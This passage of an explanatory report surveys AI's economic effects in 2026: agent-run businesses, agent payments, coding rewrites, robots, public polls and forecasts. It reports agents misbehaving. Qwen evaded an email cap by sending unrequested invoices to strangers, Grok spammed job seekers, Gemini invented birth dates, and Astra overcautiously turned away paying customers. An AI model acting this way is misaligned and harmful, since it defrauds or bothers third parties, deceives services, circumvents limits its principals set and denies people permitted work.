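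*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days the tokens cost at least as much as the customers paid. Many cafés with human managers also fail, so one café and one shop are weak evidence about AI managers in general, but they show how far an agent can get in setting up a business. Fortune (2026) describes an agent that advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and offered jobs without a person making any of the decisions.

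Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a somewhat larger sample. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and ran them for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. The rules, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists, included delivery within 24 hours and a ban on unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of computing:

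| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent very little. It read the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away, and it filed 21 requests for human help. Fable found customers, mainly for same-day funeral programmes and for the energy reports that builders need for permits. GPT-6 Astra ends the year with about $15,500 on average in the simulated Vending-Bench 2, where the vending machine has customers from the start and the agent doesn't have to find them, as it would for a new website.

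Agents with fewer rules did worse. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers and used up about $2,800 in computing and $360 in cash. When Qwen 3.8 reached its limit on outgoing emails, it started sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe emails those. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 sent so much spam to job seekers that one of them started a public discussion about it. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

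Agents have also exceeded their assigned limits in more serious ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes one example, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### How agents pay, and who the buyer is

The law doesn't let an AI own money, so an agent always spends somebody else's. The simplest way to fund an agent is to give it a card or a bank account with a low balance, as Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs did. The low balance limits how much the agent can spend, but it can still cause trouble in other ways, as Qwen's invoices showed.

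Card networks offer more control. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give agents stand-in card numbers, like those in ChatGPT Wallet. The bank can cap the amount or cancel the number without replacing the card. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds a signed record of what the buyer wanted. When the factory owner is at the computer, they sign the exact order, such as one pump seal from a specific supplier for $140. They can also sign conditions before going to sleep, such as a 25 mm seal for under $200, and the agent may buy one that meets them. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can compare the order with the signed conditions.

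Card fees make payments of a fraction of a cent impractical. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 that lets AI agents make such payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. When an agent requests data, the website replies with a price, the agent's software pays, and the site sends the data. A mistaken stablecoin payment is hard to reverse.

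When an AI agent buys something, the legal buyer is the person or company using it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The user therefore has to pay for what the agent buys. If the agent orders 100 items by mistake, the user may have to rely on the shop's returns policy, unless the shop should have noticed the error. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but a bank could argue that anyone who gives an agent a card has authorised what it buys. Courts have hardly begun to deal with this question.

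A company is responsible for what its AI tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

People can agree to leave a whole negotiation to agents. Anthropic set up a marketplace on Slack in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. The agents could not consult the employees they represented once trading began, and the employees exchanged the actual goods afterward.

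The rest of the web is still designed for human customers, with sign-up forms that ask for a date of birth, for example. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses, Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth, while Fable refused to. Astra would not even accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon needed less human help as a result, but false details could get a company's accounts closed.

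### More code, fewer extra products

Some of the best commercial results from agents are rewrites of existing software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript that now belongs to Anthropic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it converted about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could read carefully.

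GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work, backed by a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

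AI agents are well suited to rewriting existing software because the old program shows what the new one should do. Developers can run both on the same inputs and look for differences. A new product has no earlier version to compare against, and someone has to decide what it should do.

Everyday programming has also sped up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is a fairly good sign for quality, though the company could only reverse mistakes that somebody noticed. The doubling may also overstate the gain in output, because the order gave developers a reason to split one change into two.

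More code doesn't necessarily give users more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have made each release better, but downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that users didn't find the software much more valuable or didn't hear about it. Users also have limited time to try new programs.

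### Call centres and GDP

Customer service is one of the few occupations that have lost jobs as chatbots have spread around the world. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

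The timing of the decline is consistent with AI being the cause, but companies also cut such jobs when they move services online or want to save money. In the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, the industry association says that contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later the company was hiring people again because the quality of service had suffered.

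AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP) through investment or through productivity, which makes its effect on the whole economy easy to misread. Investment counts as soon as a company builds a data centre, even if the building never earns anything. Productivity rises only when people produce more with the same work and equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom, which presumably leads shareholders to spend more.

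These figures are small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to foreign suppliers, only $30 million counts towards US GDP. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Much of AI's economic effect so far has therefore come from building it and from investors' hopes for it, rather than from the work it does.

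### Humanoid robots

Andon Labs' agent Luna hired people for its shop because general-purpose robots were not ready, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. In the most promising recent factory result, Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Google DeepMind described the demonstration as a proof of concept.

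At one part a minute, a robot with that success rate would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a worker needed two minutes to fix each failure, the robot would need less than 40 minutes of help per shift, which might be acceptable. If each failure stopped the production line, everyone on the line would lose that time. A success rate also doesn't measure how much help the robot had, whether from people beside it or by remote control.

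In a longer trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, which ended in 2025, robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. Figure said its target was zero human interventions per shift.

A few humanoid robots are in regular commercial use. Since 2024, the logistics company GXO has paid to use Digit, a robot made by Agility Robotics, to move plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia. The scale is small. By November 2025 the robots had moved 100,000 crates, or about 200 a day, which one person could probably move in an hour or two.

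Homes are much less predictable than warehouses. When 1X opened orders for its $20,000 household robot Neo in October 2025, the company planned to have employees control the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores Neo couldn't do alone. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them from Chinese companies. Many went to laboratories, schools and entertainment venues.

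### Driverless taxis and industrial robots

Driverless taxis are much further along in commercial use. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas with a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides per car per day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides in a week in October 2025. Tesla was well behind. It started its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car.

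Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send requests for advice to remote assistants, for example about which lane to take around roadworks. In early 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo says the assistants respond to the requests and don't steer the cars.

Driverless cars that need human help only occasionally can still be delayed when many need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached dead traffic lights at the same time and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests piled up, and some cars stopped and blocked the street. People also have to clean, charge and sometimes rescue the cars. In Atlanta, Waymo has tried paying delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open, because the cars can't drive off until somebody does.

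Ordinary industrial robots do the most work, and most of them repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million in factories at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years, whereas robots and factories double about once a year in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario for an industrial explosion.

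| Machine | Stage | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid at Mercedes-Benz (2026) | Demonstration | Unclear |
| Figure's robots at BMW (to 2025) | Pilot | Target of no interventions in a shift |
| Digit at GXO (since 2024) | Routine service, on a small scale | People fill the crates; remote help unclear |
| 1X's Neo (orders from 2025) | Early sales to households | Remote operators for chores it can't do |
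| Waymo's taxis | Routine service | About one remote assistant per 43 cars |
| Industrial robots | Routine service | Programming and repairs, but usually no remote operator |

### Why better scores have had small economic effects

Benchmarks count solved problems, while the economic effect depends on how much money people spend on such problems. Economists often use a simple approximation:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy that AI affects × average cost saving there

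In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect tasks worth 4.6% of the economy over ten years and cut their costs by 14.4%. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 0.66%. Today's models can do more than Acemoglu assumed, but the formula still helps explain why large improvements in AI can have little effect on GDP. A model can go from solving none of the problems on a physics benchmark to solving all of them with almost no direct effect on GDP, because physicists' calculations are a tiny part of the economy. The formula works less well for inventions, because a calculation that led to a new material for pump seals could be worth much more than the cost of the physicist's time.

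Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and they expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy. GDP leaves out benefits that nobody pays for. If a free chatbot helps a factory owner fix a pump without calling a mechanic, GDP may even fall slightly.

Checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. Even the best models fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test, so someone would have had to go over their work. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, an agent can attempt it almost for free, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the work isn't good enough, the person does the whole job again:

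| How often the agent's work is acceptable | Person's average time per job |
|---|---|
| 16% | 70 minutes |
| 33% | 60 minutes |
| 83% | 30 minutes |
| 100%, but someone still checks | 20 minutes |
| Reliable enough that nobody checks | Almost none |

In this example, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 30% would look impressive on a benchmark but save no time. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index in July had a success rate of about 16%, which would make the job slower. The biggest saving comes last, when people trust the agent enough to stop checking its work, although its score may hardly change at that point.

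A slightly better model might also turn a loss into a profit. Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710 and brought in $698. According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched the 4% and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, it would have brought in about $1,640 and nearly covered its costs, excluding computing. The owner of a profitable model could then start a thousand similar businesses, at least until they were bidding against each other for the same advertisements.

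## What the public wants and what forecasters expect

When pollsters describe superintelligence to Americans, most say they don't want companies to build it, at least until it is safe. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it could arrive. In November 2026, a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI would probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. Three years earlier, AI researchers had expected comparable abilities in the 2040s or later.

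### The poll released with the October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults online for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the full text of the two technology descriptions that respondents read. "Expert-level AI" would work autonomously and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

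| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous, in the pollsters' classification | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% in the institute's headline combines the first two answers for superhuman AI, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows. A minority of people would never allow superhuman AI.

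Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's announcement that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this number by subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". But another 11% or so wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which many AI companies would say they are doing.

Many people saw good arguments on both sides. Two thirds thought creating abundance was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

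Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which gave an advantage to people who already followed news about AI's dangers. The gap is therefore not good evidence that people turn against superintelligence as they learn about AI. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development.

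### The polls of autumn 2026

Within a week of the Sanders-Casar bill's announcement, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The proposal combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone. Respondents also couldn't have known the bill's final wording, which came out two weeks later.

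In late September, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that would outdo people at almost everything, including science, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The 58% isn't comparable with the 64% from a year earlier, because the sample, the definition and the question had all changed.

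Other pollsters asked about powerful AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When people had to choose the greater worry, 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

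| Poll | Sample | Main result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% against superhuman AI, at least until it is safe | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% for a pause and a ban | A progressive polling firm; Common Dreams names no funder |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% against building superintelligent AI | Published by the firm; Mousicos mentions no client |
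| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | 30% for stopping until safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast | The Associated Press and NORC |

Many of the most striking poll numbers come from groups that want stricter rules, such as the AI Policy Institute. In an older YouGov poll it commissioned, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But the university and news polls also show widespread worry, so sponsorship can't fully explain these results.

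### How the question shapes the answer

No published poll seems to have asked people what they think "superintelligence" means. The closest evidence is search data. *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reports that people in every US state still search for "artificial intelligence" more than for "super intelligence". The president's new name for AI evidently hasn't caught on, but search data can't show whether someone who types "superintelligence" means ChatGPT or a machine that could overthrow a government.

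Pollsters deal with this by supplying a definition, which then influences people's answers. In the October 2025 poll, the share saying "never" rose from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI. Besides describing a more capable AI, the second description told respondents that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of "extreme" rather than "significant" risks. It is unclear from the results which of these differences led more people to say "never".

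In the experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people read short passages about AI. A passage on AI's dangers could shift their views, but describing AI in human terms made little difference. The experiment measured only immediate effects, so years of hearing that AI "thinks" and "wants" might still matter.

The answers a poll offers may matter even more. In the October 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose to stop until safety could be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who would accept a pause but prefers a slowdown can support the pause in the October poll and choose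 the slowdown in Quinnipiac's.

Polls like these can show that voters would probably welcome stricter rules, but not that superintelligence is dangerous or close, since respondents know of it mostly from the news, films and the pollster's description. They are also a poor guide to what people would accept if a ban had a visible drawback, such as a delayed cancer drug. A pollster could learn more by giving randomly chosen groups different definitions, with and without the risks, and asking everyone the same question.

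### The gap in the 2023 expert survey

Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

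Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and two random groups of that size are very unlikely to have had such different beliefs beforehand.

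One likely reason is that the occupation group first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. A researcher who has just pictured a surgeon may find full automation harder to imagine than one who has read "every task". Both groups had instructions to consider what would be feasible rather than what society would adopt, but the word "occupation" may still have reminded people of licences, employers and customers.

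The dates were also unstable over time. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164, so a year of progress, including the release of ChatGPT, brought them forward by 13 and 48 years. Surveys like this one are good evidence that researchers' expected dates are moving closer, but poor evidence for any particular year.

A machine could beat every worker by only a little, so neither question was about superintelligence in the usual sense. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of the "every task" milestone, and a 60% chance that they would within 30 years.

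### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. By its definitions, the leading AI company has an "automated coder" if it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" if it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither system would have to be superintelligent, since even one that excelled at AI research could be mediocre at other work, such as diplomacy.

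The group's forecasts moved quickly in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November 10, he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

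METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November change. It implies that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. But the factor would be about 1.2 at the low end of the range METR considered unsurprising and 2.1 at the high end, if the same share of the increase is credited to AI. At 1.2, the world would probably be behind the scenario.

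The group had already changed its methods in August. Its model had relied on METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. It subtracts 1 from the speedup, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the remainder doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after 18 months. The speedup is easier to relate to the automated coder milestone than a time horizon is, but this method depends on knowing the current speedup, and programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own.

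Other people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of the changes, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of the forecasts probably are too. The round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

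Headlines can make such forecasts sound firmer than they are. The headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) includes the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could be true even if the chance were only 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a broader panel about precisely defined outcomes. The panel includes hundreds of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. In the first results, from late 2025, they gave an average chance of about 23% to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

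Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, an online platform. Its main question about general AI requires a system that can both pass a long, adversarial conversation test and assemble a complicated model car with robot hands. Around the start of 2026, the median forecast was about 2033. Someone who expects brilliant software in 2028 but clumsy robots until 2035 should answer 2035, so the question may mostly measure expectations about robots.

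| Milestone | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Superintelligence | *AI 2027* scenario, April 2025 | By the end of 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
| Superhuman AI | US adults, October 2025 | 49% expect it within five years |
| Machines better at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
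| General AI that can also build a model car | Metaculus, around the start of 2026 | About 2033 |
| Robot that can wire a new house | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by about 2040 |

The public's figure, from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is much closer to today's boldest forecasts than to the researchers' 2023 forecasts. This doesn't show that the public is better at forecasting, because respondents had just read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks.

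### How earlier forecasts have done

Experts have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take about 27 years to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 60% chance that such a problem would be solved by 2040 with substantial help from AI, and this happened within a year of the panel's first published results.

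In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it a 2.3% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, but across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

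*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. Superintelligence would instead arrive in mid-2029 at 65% of that pace, or around the end of 2028 at 75%.

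Progress could be behind the scenario in July and five months ahead in November because the two comparisons looked at different things. The first was about how far AI had come, and the second was about how much AI was speeding up research. The second figure depends much more on METR's judgement, so the two results together are weaker support for 2027 than the November forecast alone suggests.

Bold forecasts about AI's general ability and about robots have often failed. In March 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. That still hasn't happened on a strict reading, because people remain better at some intellectual work. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but in February 2026 even Waymo, the leading American service, had only about 3,000 cars.

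Robot forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Holson, who designed the "Olympic" events for household robots, admits he underestimated the robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2026 that robots in real use would still be far less dexterous than human hands in 2036. Later that year, Google DeepMind's robot picked up pastries with tongs every time, but the company designed the tests. A robot that could reliably fit pump seals in unfamiliar factories would be much better evidence that Brooks is wrong.
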